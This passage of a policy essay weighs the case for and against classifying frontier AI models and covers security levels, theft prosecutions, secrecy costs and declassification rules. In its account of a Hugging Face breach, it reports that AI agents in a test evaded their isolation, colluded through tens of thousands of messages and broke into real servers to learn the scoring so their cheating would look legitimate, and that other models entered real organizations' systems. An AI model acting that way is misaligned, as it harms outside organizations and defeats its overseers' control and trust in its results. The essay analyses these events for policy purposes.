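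Her protection against retaliation depends on which agency the work is for. Two general statutes protect contractors' employees who tell members or committees of Congress about gross mismanagement, lawbreaking or specific dangers to public safety, but National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) notes that they don't apply to elements of the intelligence community. An engineer working on the Air Force's decoy could probably use them, but one working on the NSA's benchmark would have to rely on separate rules for intelligence staff. None of these laws lets her give secrets to someone who isn't authorized to receive them.

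Executive Order 14438 leaves the whistleblower laws in place but doesn't mention employees. A manager who learns that an engineer has spoken to a committee may not know whether the company must tell the White House, and may treat a lawful report as a breach.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report AI security lapses or failures to deal with serious dangers. This would help the developer's uncleared staff, who know far more about the commercial model than any inspector general. As introduced, the bill does not appear to create a channel for reporting classified information. It could protect an engineer's job after a lawful report, but it would not legalize disclosures that other laws prohibit.

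### Cleared reviewers and unclassified summaries

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations as third parties. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money. But they depend on the government, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They could catch a badly designed test, but the public would not see the tasks, the scores or any disagreement with the NSA. Officials could reduce this problem by letting a center announce whether it agreed with each decision.

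The same proposal would have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. A hospital could then judge whether to apply. It still might not learn who else had access or, unless officials had to give reasons, why they had turned it down.

Unclassified summaries would help Congress and the public more directly. A summary could describe the kind of attack a model can carry out and whether serious faults remain. The test tasks would stay secret, as would anything else officials chose to leave out. If Congress asked, GAO's cleared auditors could compare a summary with the full report to check for misleading omissions.

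These proposals would not let the university group repeat the NSA's test unless the government also published a second set of tasks that resembled the secret ones but contained no live vulnerabilities. Cleared staff could run several models on both sets and announce how closely the results agreed. Developers would eventually train their models on the public tasks, so someone would have to keep writing new ones.

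## The case for secrecy

The main argument for keeping powerful AI models secret is that someone will otherwise steal them. It has five premises:

1. Some models give whoever holds them decisive military or cyber power, or soon will.
2. Rival states are trying to steal these models.
3. A company can't stop a determined state by itself.
4. Government secrecy rules would make theft much less likely.
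5. The protection is worth more than the rules cost.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in an online essay, *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that AI able to do the work of AI researchers was plausible by 2027 and that AI companies' security was far too weak to keep Chinese intelligence out. He wanted to protect training methods as well as weights, and expected the government to eventually run a national project with the core researchers in a secure facility. Nearly everything about frontier development would then be secret. The government has so far chosen the much looser tests and release controls of 2026.

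Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wants less secrecy than that. He is a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, which makes him an unusual advocate for more secrecy. He would leave low-risk models largely alone. For models of intermediate risk, developers would have to publish safety information, but the state would enforce secrecy for weights, new algorithms and other especially sensitive assets. A new classification system would treat only the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Officials would sort models by criteria such as their capacity for strategic planning and autonomous decisions.

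The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* accepts the first three premises but does not propose classifying anything. It recommends that the government share intelligence about attackers, publish security guidance and put one agency in charge of supporting AI developers. It is therefore possible to be very worried about theft and still doubt that legal secrecy is the remedy.

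### How dangerous the models are

The most dramatic evidence for the first premise is second-hand. In June, Senator Warner said the NSA's head had told him that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems, but an anonymous official described something more modest. The July break-in at Hugging Face is better documented. OpenAI's agents got into a real company's servers without anyone having told them to. In early 2025, by contrast, The Cipher Brief's example of an impressive attack was a model that took 246 actions to infiltrate a simulated copy of a credit agency's network.

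This is good evidence that the models are dangerous, but it doesn't show that any one of them is decisive. A model that finds flaws in a system also helps the system's owners repair them, so much of the advantage goes to whoever gets the model first, and that advantage shrinks as others get similar models. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, Anthropic claimed that other public models could find the same flaws. If that was right, a thief who stole Fable 5 to look for those flaws would have gained little that he couldn't get by paying for access to another model. There is less public evidence about weapons, partly because the best evidence would probably be secret.

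### What the court records show about theft

Linwei Ding, then a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to prosecutors. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the files contained designs for Google's AI chips and networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. These files covered the infrastructure for building AI models, and the accounts of the case don't mention any model's weights. While still employed at Google, Ding set up a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large models.

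In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August, though the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* still describes theft for the benefit of China. He ruled that no rational jury could have been sure that, when Ding took the files, he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison for the trade secret offenses, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

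The case is weaker evidence for the second premise than people often assume, since the court did not find that a state was behind the theft. But it is rather good evidence for the third. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding carried on for about a year at one of the richest technology companies in the world, and a trained spy would presumably have done better.

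The second case has not reached trial, so the following are allegations. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on October 9. AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that he is charged with intercepting oral communications, not espionage, and that OpenAI had no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights or source code.

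Prosecutors have described the case differently at different hearings. In October they called Alfozan a danger to national security and said a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project. Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, add that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his whole bond. Prosecutors later told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign state. At the next hearing they said they had found trade secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of which allegedly captured meetings at OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, the judge said there was "no spy story" at that point and released him on a $1 million bond.

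On November 25 prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive contact with its officials. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives December 3 as the hearing date. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on January 20. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, has already cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States, though Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call it state-sponsored.

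Neither case proves that a government has stolen a frontier model. But court records are a poor place to look for proof, because they cover only people who were caught and whom officials were willing to prosecute. The Cipher Brief mentions a 2023 breach that exposed design details from OpenAI's internal messages. Chinese hackers have taken so much from other American industries that they are likely trying to get into AI companies too. The second premise is probably true, but the public evidence for it is mostly inference from motive and past conduct.

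### Security levels and who could enforce them

The security a company needs depends on who is attacking it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organization RAND, defines five security levels for AI developers. Each level would probably stop a given kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
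| SL2 | Professional hackers making a modest, opportunistic attempt |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, and employees who turn against the company |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies when the target is a top priority |

An attacker of the last kind might have a thousand people working for years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Some could hack the network while others recruited employees, tampered with hardware before delivery, or studied a data center's power use for clues about the models inside. To resist all this, a developer would need its own isolated servers, guards, and a check on where every component came from. The third premise looks strong at this level, because even a company that can buy guards and isolated computers can't run agents inside a foreign intelligence service to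 learn what attacks it is planning.

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI laboratory doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so SL5's strictest rules would apply only to small groups. He also noted that, however secure the laboratory is, nobody has a reliable way to prevent attackers from extracting sensitive information, including the weights, through a model sold over the internet. Researchers have recovered parts of one OpenAI model by sending it queries. Distillation attacks don't need the weights at all, because they use only a model's answers.

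RAND returned to the subject a year later and asked who should make companies adopt such protections. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven existing American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They describe four approaches:

- Congress could require every developer of high-risk models to meet security standards. Officials would inspect the companies and try to break into their systems, and could suspend the operations of those that failed.
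- The government could make good security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies.
- The industry could certify its own members and publish the names of those that did not comply.
- Companies could regulate themselves, with government help on threat intelligence, staff vetting and test attacks. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 is close to this.

Mitch and colleagues rate the first approach highest for security and the last lowest. But the first would also burden the industry most, while self-regulation would not burden it at all. These ratings are informed judgments, since nobody has tried all four on AI companies. None of the four requires anyone to classify a model. Even the strictest would work much as nuclear safety rules do, with a statute, inspectors and penalties.

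### What classification adds to good security

If the first RAND approach can require defenses against foreign states, it isn't obvious what classification would add. Marking a file Secret doesn't make it harder to copy. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a very large number of documents that were already classified. The NSA tightened its controls afterward. Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, oversaw measures that included closer monitoring of staff, and the agency began requiring two authorized people to approve the riskiest tasks. A company could adopt both measures now without any change in the law.

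Classification adds some things that inspectors and locks can't, and the first is easier prosecution. Ding escaped the espionage charges because prosecutors could not prove what he knew about the Chinese government. Their task would have been easier if the files had been classified and he had held them as a cleared contractor, because it can be a crime for such a person to knowingly take classified documents home, whoever they are for. This would matter mainly when prosecutors suspect a foreign state is involved but can't prove it, because a thief who is plainly working for a foreign government already faces up to 15 years in prison for economic espionage.

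Classification would also restrict people who have legitimate access to the secrets. A researcher who leaves one AI company for another takes what she knows with her, and California, where most of these companies are, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Her old employer can sue if she hands over specific trade secrets, but it is hard to distinguish those from her general skill. If the methods were classified, she and her colleagues would have to keep them secret for as long as they stayed classified. The company could no longer choose to publish them or share them with a foreign partner. These restrictions are probably the biggest protection that classification would add for algorithmic secrets.

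Classification adds much less protection for weights. They can take up terabytes, so people are very unlikely to leak them by accident or memorize them, and a closed developer already has strong reasons not to release them. Isolated computers, limits on copying and a requirement for two people's approval would provide most of the protection needed. Arnold's plan would be easier to defend if it relied on inspected security for weights and classified only the few methods that could not be protected otherwise, though the government would also find those methods the hardest to classify lawfully.

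### How long the secret would last

A rival that can't steal a method may discover it independently. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s, a standard AI chip, can provide. Many universities could afford that. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills, and they read the same papers and have many of the same ideas.

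Rediscovery is harder than this suggests. Scher also reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that the benefits of several of the most important innovations vary with scale. Finding out which ideas work at large scale takes a lot of computing power. The most valuable secret may therefore be a short list of what worked in a large training run and what didn't, which would save a rival many failed experiments. Someone could learn it by listening to a meeting, which protecting a data center would not prevent.

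The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long an advantage lasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The Cipher Brief's figure of 7 to 10 months, from early 2025, is for the gap between Chinese and American AI. Both estimates are more than a year old and predate Mythos, so the gaps may well be different now. They also depend on more than how quickly developers rediscover advances independently. If some catch up by copying the answers of closed models or by theft, better security would make the gaps longer.

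Even a short gap doesn't defeat the argument for protecting weights. A rival that rediscovers a method must still pay to train a model with it, whereas a rival that steals the weights does not. The published gap is also measured between publicly available models, and a developer's unreleased models may be well ahead of those. The Cipher Brief describes unreleased models as the most valuable target, especially those that companies use to speed up their own AI research. It warns that a thief could use one to train smaller, cheaper models and so get around American limits on chip exports. Rediscovery is therefore a strong objection to keeping methods secret for the long term, but a fairly weak objection to guarding an unreleased model's weights for six months.

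### An illustration with invented numbers

The fifth premise compares a gain with a cost, and a simple calculation shows how demanding it is. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a country leads its rival by *L* months and would lose that lead if the rival stole its best model. Secrecy rules cut the probability of theft by *p*, so on average they preserve *p* × *L* months of lead. The same rules slow the country's own research by a fraction *s* for *T* months, which costs *s* × *T* months of progress. Secrecy pays only if

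*p* × *L* > *s* × *T*, or in other words *p* > *s* × *T* / *L*.

If the lead is four months, near the estimates above, and the rules last a year, then *L* = 4 and *T* = 12.

| Slowdown (*s*) | Progress lost in a year | Cut in the probability of theft needed (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 months | More than 0.75 |
| 10% | 1.2 months | More than 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.6 months | More than 0.15 |

The cut is in percentage points, so it can't be larger than the initial risk. If the chance of theft that year was 40 percent without the rules, even perfect secrecy could not justify a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. To justify a 25 percent slowdown, the rules would have to turn a nearly certain theft into an unlikely one. A longer lead greatly strengthens the case for secrecy. If an unreleased model is eight months ahead, every figure in the last column halves.

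The calculation should also be done separately for security and for classification, because a combined result can hide the fact that one is worthwhile and the other is not. Advocates of "military-grade" protection tend to present the two as a package. Suppose that strict security lowers the chance of theft from 60 percent to 30 percent and slows research by 5 percent. It preserves 1.2 months of lead and loses 0.6. Suppose that classifying the model and its methods then lowers the chance to 20 percent but raises the total slowdown to 15 percent, which preserves another 0.4 months and loses another 1.2. The package as a whole preserves 1.6 months and loses 1.8, so someone who considered only the total might reject the security along with the classification. With slightly different numbers, the total would be positive, and they might accept the classification even though it loses more time than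 it preserves.

The formula treats every month of lead as equally valuable, although a month could matter far more just before a model becomes able to automate AI research. It assumes that the rival's own progress stays the same, but a rival that relies on published American research would slow down if publication stopped. It leaves out sabotage, which good security would also make harder, and the loss of outside scrutiny. It also assumes that a longer lead is good, but that depends on what the leader does with it and how frightened the others become.

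### Terrorists and criminals

The most serious omission is misuse. A ransomware gang or a terrorist group isn't in a race, so the formula gives no value to keeping weights away from it. But many people think preventing misuse is the best reason to guard a model. Whoever has the weights can remove the safeguards, and if a thief posts the weights online, nobody can get them back.

To include this, one could add a second gain, *q* × *H*, where *q* is the cut in the probability that such a group obtains the weights and *H* is the number of months of progress that the country would give up to avoid the resulting harm. Suppose again that a 25 percent slowdown loses three months, but that it cuts the chance of theft by a rival state by only 0.3, which preserves 1.2 months. The second gain would then have to exceed the remaining 1.8 months. If *q* is 0.05, *H* must be more than 36 months. It would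 be absurd to give up three years of progress to prevent a wave of bank fraud, but perhaps reasonable to do so to prevent an engineered pandemic.

This strengthens the case for security more than the case for classification. Most criminals can't mount an operation like a state's, so reaching SL3 would stop many of them and cost a company much less than reaching SL5. A state could also steal the weights and then lose control of them, which is a reason to go beyond SL3 for the most capable models.

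Secrecy can give defenders some months to repair their systems before criminals get these capabilities, but not much longer if open-weight models soon catch up. The delay is worth the drawbacks of secrecy only if hospitals, banks and power companies can get early access to the model, or at least to a list of the flaws it found.

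## The case against secrecy

Lost research time is only one cost of secrecy. Critics make five separate arguments against it, and a person could accept any one of them without the others:

1. Errors in a secret system take longer to find.
2. Safety methods spread more slowly between developers.
3. Compartments and clearances slow research and exclude talented people.
4. A few people gain great power that the public can't check.
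5. Rivals assume the worst and race.

The first four would apply even to a country with no rivals.

### Errors that outsiders find

The first argument assumes that powerful AI systems have serious faults that their developers miss or misunderstand, and that outsiders would find some of them if they knew enough about the systems. The best recent evidence comes from the aftermath of the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

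OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that an internal team noticed forbidden communication and internet access about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. On-call staff then decided the test could continue. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were the attackers.

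Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research added much to this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents could already produce the answers to their test and mainly wanted to learn how it was scored, so that their cheating would look legitimate. Press accounts had often assumed that the agents wanted the answers, and a developer that believed this might only have hidden the answers better.

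The news had its clearest effect at Anthropic, which began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's models had entered real organizations' systems, the earliest in April. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed.

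If OpenAI's test had been a classified government exercise, Hugging Face could still have announced that someone had attacked it. But it might never have learned who or why, and Anthropic would have had much less reason to search its records. Officials could have warned a few cleared people at Anthropic, who would have had to direct engineers, an outside testing company and the victims without explaining why. Anthropic's search would probably have started later and found less.

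This investigation was not fully independent. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They agreed the questions with OpenAI, but the company set the period and could remove non-public information. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyze most of the records. METR has since obtained better terms from Anthropic, including an initial eight weeks and permission for employees to share confidential information.

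A detailed account of a break-in can teach other attackers, which is a reason to leave out details but not to keep the incident secret. Anthropic found its three incidents on July 24, before Hugging Face published its technical report on July 29 and a month before OpenAI's full report. To find them, it needed to know little more than that another company's models had escaped from a test.

### Safety methods that stay in one company

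Different companies' models often share faults, so a fix that one company finds could help the others. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the companies' research on how models work "disjointed".

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident contains findings that other developers could use. Its agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that training had sometimes rewarded a model for breaking the rules. Another developer could check its own training for the same problem and give its models an acceptable way to stop.

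Companies already keep many findings secret for commercial reasons, so classification would not be the only obstacle to sharing them. But a company can decide to publish a trade secret after an accident, as OpenAI did with some of its findings, while it could not decide to publish classified information.

Developers could also share findings confidentially. Frazier and Rozenshtein point to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which leading companies exchange safety information. They propose that the president use the Defense Production Act to support voluntary agreements between the companies, which would then have a defense against antitrust claims. A warning might reach the largest developers faster this way than through a published paper.

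A confidential sharing agreement would not reach most universities or small developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein themselves mention a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that used publicly supported computing to study security problems in AI coding assistants. Such a team would probably not be part of the agreement. Confidential sharing therefore works best as a first step, while developers repair a dangerous fault.

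A government may want a rival to have a safety method. In 1962 John McNaughton, a US Defense Department official, publicly described locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar. He could explain the idea without revealing the design.

### Slower research and lost talent

Compartments separate people who could solve a problem together, and clearance rules keep others out entirely. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made a similar complaint in an October 2026 memo quoted by ExecutiveGov, writing that the department's outdated classification procedures slow innovation "by trapping vital data in stovepipes." He was arguing for an AI tool to fix the problem, but an official in his position has little reason to invent it.

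Information can fail to reach the people who need it even without legal barriers. The OpenAI leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board that an internal team had seen in late May. If the two groups had worked in separate compartments, the team might have needed permission to tell the leaders.

The physicist Richard Feynman described a more dangerous case from the Manhattan Project. Workers at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, were storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them enough physics to recognize the danger. Feynman persuaded the managers that they could not make the plant safe unless its engineers knew more. He also recalled that a group doing calculations at Los Alamos worked far faster once its members learned what the calculations were for. These are one man's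 recollections, but the Oak Ridge case shows how secrecy can itself create a safety problem.

The Manhattan Project succeeded despite its secrecy, as defenders of secrecy can point out, but its scientists could discuss their work fairly freely with one another at Los Alamos. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted on this. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945, with many foreign-born scientists on its staff. The open discussion probably helped them finish sooner, but it also helped Klaus Fuchs pass much of what they learned to the Soviet Union. A secret AI project would face the same choice, since dividing work into compartments to limit what a spy can steal also makes it harder for honest colleagues to contribute.

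### Power without a public check

People who control a model much more capable than any other might use it to monitor a population, manipulate an election or win a war. If its capabilities are secret, few people will know enough to object. Even if they mean well, a small group of officials can misread the law or persuade each other that a risk is acceptable.

The NSA's bulk collection of American telephone records is good evidence against secrecy. The program had passed secret checks by all three branches of government. Judges on a secret court repeatedly approved it, and the congressional intelligence committees knew about it. But it did not survive public debate after Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that the law did not authorize the program, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

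The best reply to the case against secrecy is that secrecy can help the government learn how much power private companies have. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that companies may not disclose what the models they use internally can do. They propose that the government survey developers every quarter and keep the answers confidential if necessary. Companies would probably be more candid in a confidential survey than in public.

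This would help people who mainly fear the companies more than it would help those who fear the government. The executive branch would hold the answers while also buying the models and deciding how to use them in war. Congress could demand copies, subject to the legal barriers it already faces, and could publish totals or trends that do not identify any one company.

### When rivals can't see

A country can hide from its rivals what its AI can do, how it intends to use that AI, or both. Secrecy about what the AI can do can make a rival either more or less afraid.

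In the late 1950s the Soviet Union hid how few long-range missiles it had, while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about them. Many Americans believed their country had fallen behind. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Other motives contributed to that decision, but Soviet secrecy had helped create support for an American buildup that the Soviet Union then had to match.

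Secrecy about AI capabilities can also keep a rival calm. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI could give the United States an overwhelming advantage, that the United States is close to getting one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. The more a rival doubts these things, the less reassurance it needs. A public demonstration of a much stronger model could quickly remove the first two doubts.

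Publicity may have had a similar effect after AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, a British company owned by Google's parent, beat leading players at the board game Go. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. AlphaGo was a sign of what the next program might do, though it could hardly threaten China itself. Announcing an impressive result can therefore encourage a race as effectively as hiding one.

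The case against secrecy about intentions is firmer, because a rival that knows nothing about a country's plans can only act on its fears. Announcing peaceful plans may not help much, though. Patell and Guest note that leaders change, and that a government might want different things once it had far more power. A rival may reasonably wait for the country to accept limits that it could not break without harming itself.

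Governments could also offer some reassurance without revealing their methods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, discusses audits that would show whether a data center's chips were in use but not what they were computing. Inspectors could use these audits to look for undeclared training runs. He also argues that a joint project between the United States and its allies would be less adversarial than a national one. Allies would agree, but China might see little difference.

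### Why officials classify too much

All five arguments become stronger if officials hide more than they need to, and officials have admitted for decades that they do. The Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan body Congress created to study government secrecy, reported in 1997 that the government was creating roughly 400,000 new Top Secret classifications a year. It cited an estimate by Rodney McDaniel, a former National Security Council official, that only about 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. The Federation of American Scientists quoted a mid-2000s estimate, apparently from ISOO's director at the time, that over 50 percent of classified information did not need to be secret. Both percentages are informed guesses, and the wide gap between them suggests that nobody has measured the problem well.

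The system has also become more expensive. ISOO estimated that it cost government and industry $9.2 billion in 2005, excluding the CIA, which had classified its own costs. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2011), the total for 2010 was $11.42 billion, including $1.25 billion spent by industry. In fiscal 2017, the cost to government alone was over $18.39 billion, according to the ISOO report cited in infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2018).

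These totals don't measure the cost of overclassification, because they include the guards, computers and background checks that protect information which should be secret, and omit the harm that secrecy does to people who needed the information. They also aren't very reliable. ISOO's director told Federal News Network that the amount agencies spend is not well understood, and ClearanceJobs describes more recent cost figures as volatile.

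Officials have more incentive to classify information than to release it. They may lose their clearances or jobs if they wrongly release a damaging fact, but they will rarely hear about it if they wrongly mark a harmless page Secret. The people this harms never learn what they missed. Copying an old marking is also quicker than asking whether it is still needed. Suppose the classification guide for a military AI project lists "weaknesses of the model" as Secret. A tester who finds that the model misreads handwriting could argue that this wouldn't help an enemy, but marking the report Secret is safer for her.

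A new secrecy rule wouldn't necessarily spread in this way. A classification guide could list a few specific facts about a model and give each an early expiry date. But someone would have to enforce those limits on officials who gain almost nothing by following them.

### Can cleared experts replace open critics?

Defenders of secrecy often answer the first and fourth arguments by proposing that experts with clearances check the work. Such checks can be useful. In 1995 JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government, studied secret data and concluded that the United States could maintain its nuclear weapons without explosive tests. It published an unclassified summary, which helped President Clinton justify support for a complete test ban.

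Only a few experts can be cleared. A panel of 20 of them might include better specialists than Anthropic's review team did, but it would not have had Anthropic's records. Publication reaches people who hold a missing piece of evidence, and officials can't clear them in advance because nobody knows who they are.

Independence is harder to compare. The federally funded research centers that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors would depend on the government. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI but worked within limits agreed with the company. JASON proved vulnerable in 2019, when the Defense Department moved to end its contract, although the agency responsible for nuclear weapons took the group on. A university group needs no permission to test an open-weight model, but may have to work with an older or weaker system.

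Open critics have a clearer advantage in their freedom to publish. Wijk and colleagues stated at the start of their report that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This gave readers some idea of what was missing. Officials could forbid a cleared reviewer to say even that, and might publish a reassuring summary of a report she had written as a warning.

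Cleared experts are indispensable for checking material that must stay secret, such as a list of unrepaired flaws, but they can't make up for hiding material that others could safely use.

### What to withhold

The arguments for and against secrecy are stronger for some parts of an AI project than for others, so officials and companies need not treat every part alike.

| Item | Main cost of withholding it | Reasonable treatment |
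|---|---|---|
| Weights of the most dangerous models | Outsiders can't do research that requires changing the model | Keep them secret, but give outside testers controlled access |
| Algorithmic secrets | Slower research and fewer eligible staff | Let companies guard most of them; classify only methods with a specific, serious danger |
| Test results | The public and Congress can't judge the risk or the tester | Publish the type of danger and the decision; withhold tasks and unrepaired flaws |
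| Safety findings | Other developers repeat the fault | Warn affected developers first, then publish the fault and the remedy |
| Incidents | Victims stay uninformed, and other companies don't check their own records | Tell victims at once and the public within days; publish causes later, without instructions for repeating the attack |

The case for secrecy is strongest for weights, because outsiders can learn much about a model by querying it without having them. Secrecy is harder to justify for algorithms, because it has more of the drawbacks described in the third argument and a rival may rediscover them anyway. A method that made dangerous models much cheaper to build could still deserve protection for some months.

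Some safety findings are also algorithmic secrets. A technique that stops a model from abandoning its instructions during a long task makes it safer, but also more useful to an army. Publishing it would help careful developers and rivals alike. The developer could publish evidence of the fault and a test for it, while sharing the remedy with a smaller group. This would be a poor compromise if the fault could cause a disaster in a rival's model, since everyone would benefit if the rival fixed it.

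Lasting secrecy is hardest to justify for incidents, but the timing of disclosure matters. Anthropic told its testing partner and contacted the affected organizations four days after it began its review, and told the public three days after that. OpenAI published its full report 36 days after admitting responsibility. Based on these intervals, regulators could start by requiring a short notice within about a week and a fuller account within about six weeks. An agency that needed longer to repair a flaw could ask for an extension if it named the flaw to an outside reviewer and set a publication date.

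## How classification is lifted

An agency that classifies a report on an AI incident will eventually have to decide whether to release it. Under US rules, officials set an expiry date for most secrets when they classify them, and outsiders can ask for an earlier review. These rules work much better for documents, which a reviewer can read and redact, than for model weights.

### Who may declassify, and by what standard

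Obama's Executive Order 13526 gives the power to declassify information to four kinds of official:

- the person who originally classified it, if still in the same post;
- that person's successor;
- a supervisor of either one;
- anyone to whom the agency's head or senior security official has delegated the power in writing.

The first three must also hold original classification authority. The director of national intelligence can declassify information about intelligence sources, methods and activities after consulting the agency that produced it. If an agency classified information in violation of the order, ISOO's director can require the agency to declassify it, but the agency can appeal to the president.

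Officials must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standards for classification, so they ask again whether disclosure could damage national security. Suppose the NSA classified a test report because it described a flaw in a common email server. Once the server's owners have repaired the flaw, that reason no longer applies, but the report might still reveal how the agency searches for flaws. A reviewer could then release the test result and remove the description of the method.

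The president can declassify almost anything and can let others do so. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that President Trump said this in July about his appointee Bill Pulte. A former official warned that careless use of the power could expose cyber exploits, harm foreign relationships and get people killed. A list of flaws that a model found in government networks, for example, would warrant careful review before being declassified.

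### Dates set in advance

An official who classifies information must set a date or event for its declassification, based on how long it will stay sensitive. If the official can't settle on an earlier date or event, the default is ten years from the decision. The official can choose a longer period, up to 25 years, if the information is sensitive enough. The 25-year limit exempts only information that would clearly reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

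A second rule applies to old records of permanent historical value. They become declassified automatically on December 31 of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt specific information on nine grounds, including these four, which seem the most likely to matter for AI:

- It would help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction.
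- It would impair American codes or codebreaking.
- It would impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in an American weapon system.
- It would reveal current vulnerabilities of systems or infrastructure.

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several departments, has to approve these exemptions. Exempt records are normally declassified after 50 years, but an agency can ask the panel to extend that to 75 years or longer.

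Records without permanent historical value can instead stay classified until the agency is due to destroy them, so the public may never see them. Much of the routine material about a model, such as old test logs, could fall into this group. Whether anyone can study it in 2052 would depend on how an archivist had filed it decades earlier.

Automatic declassification still takes a lot of work, because agencies usually review records for exemptions before the deadline. In fiscal 2015, they reviewed about 87.2 million pages under the automatic, systematic and discretionary programs and declassified 36.8 million, or 42 percent, according to infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016). These figures are old, but they show that many pages do not become public when first reviewed.

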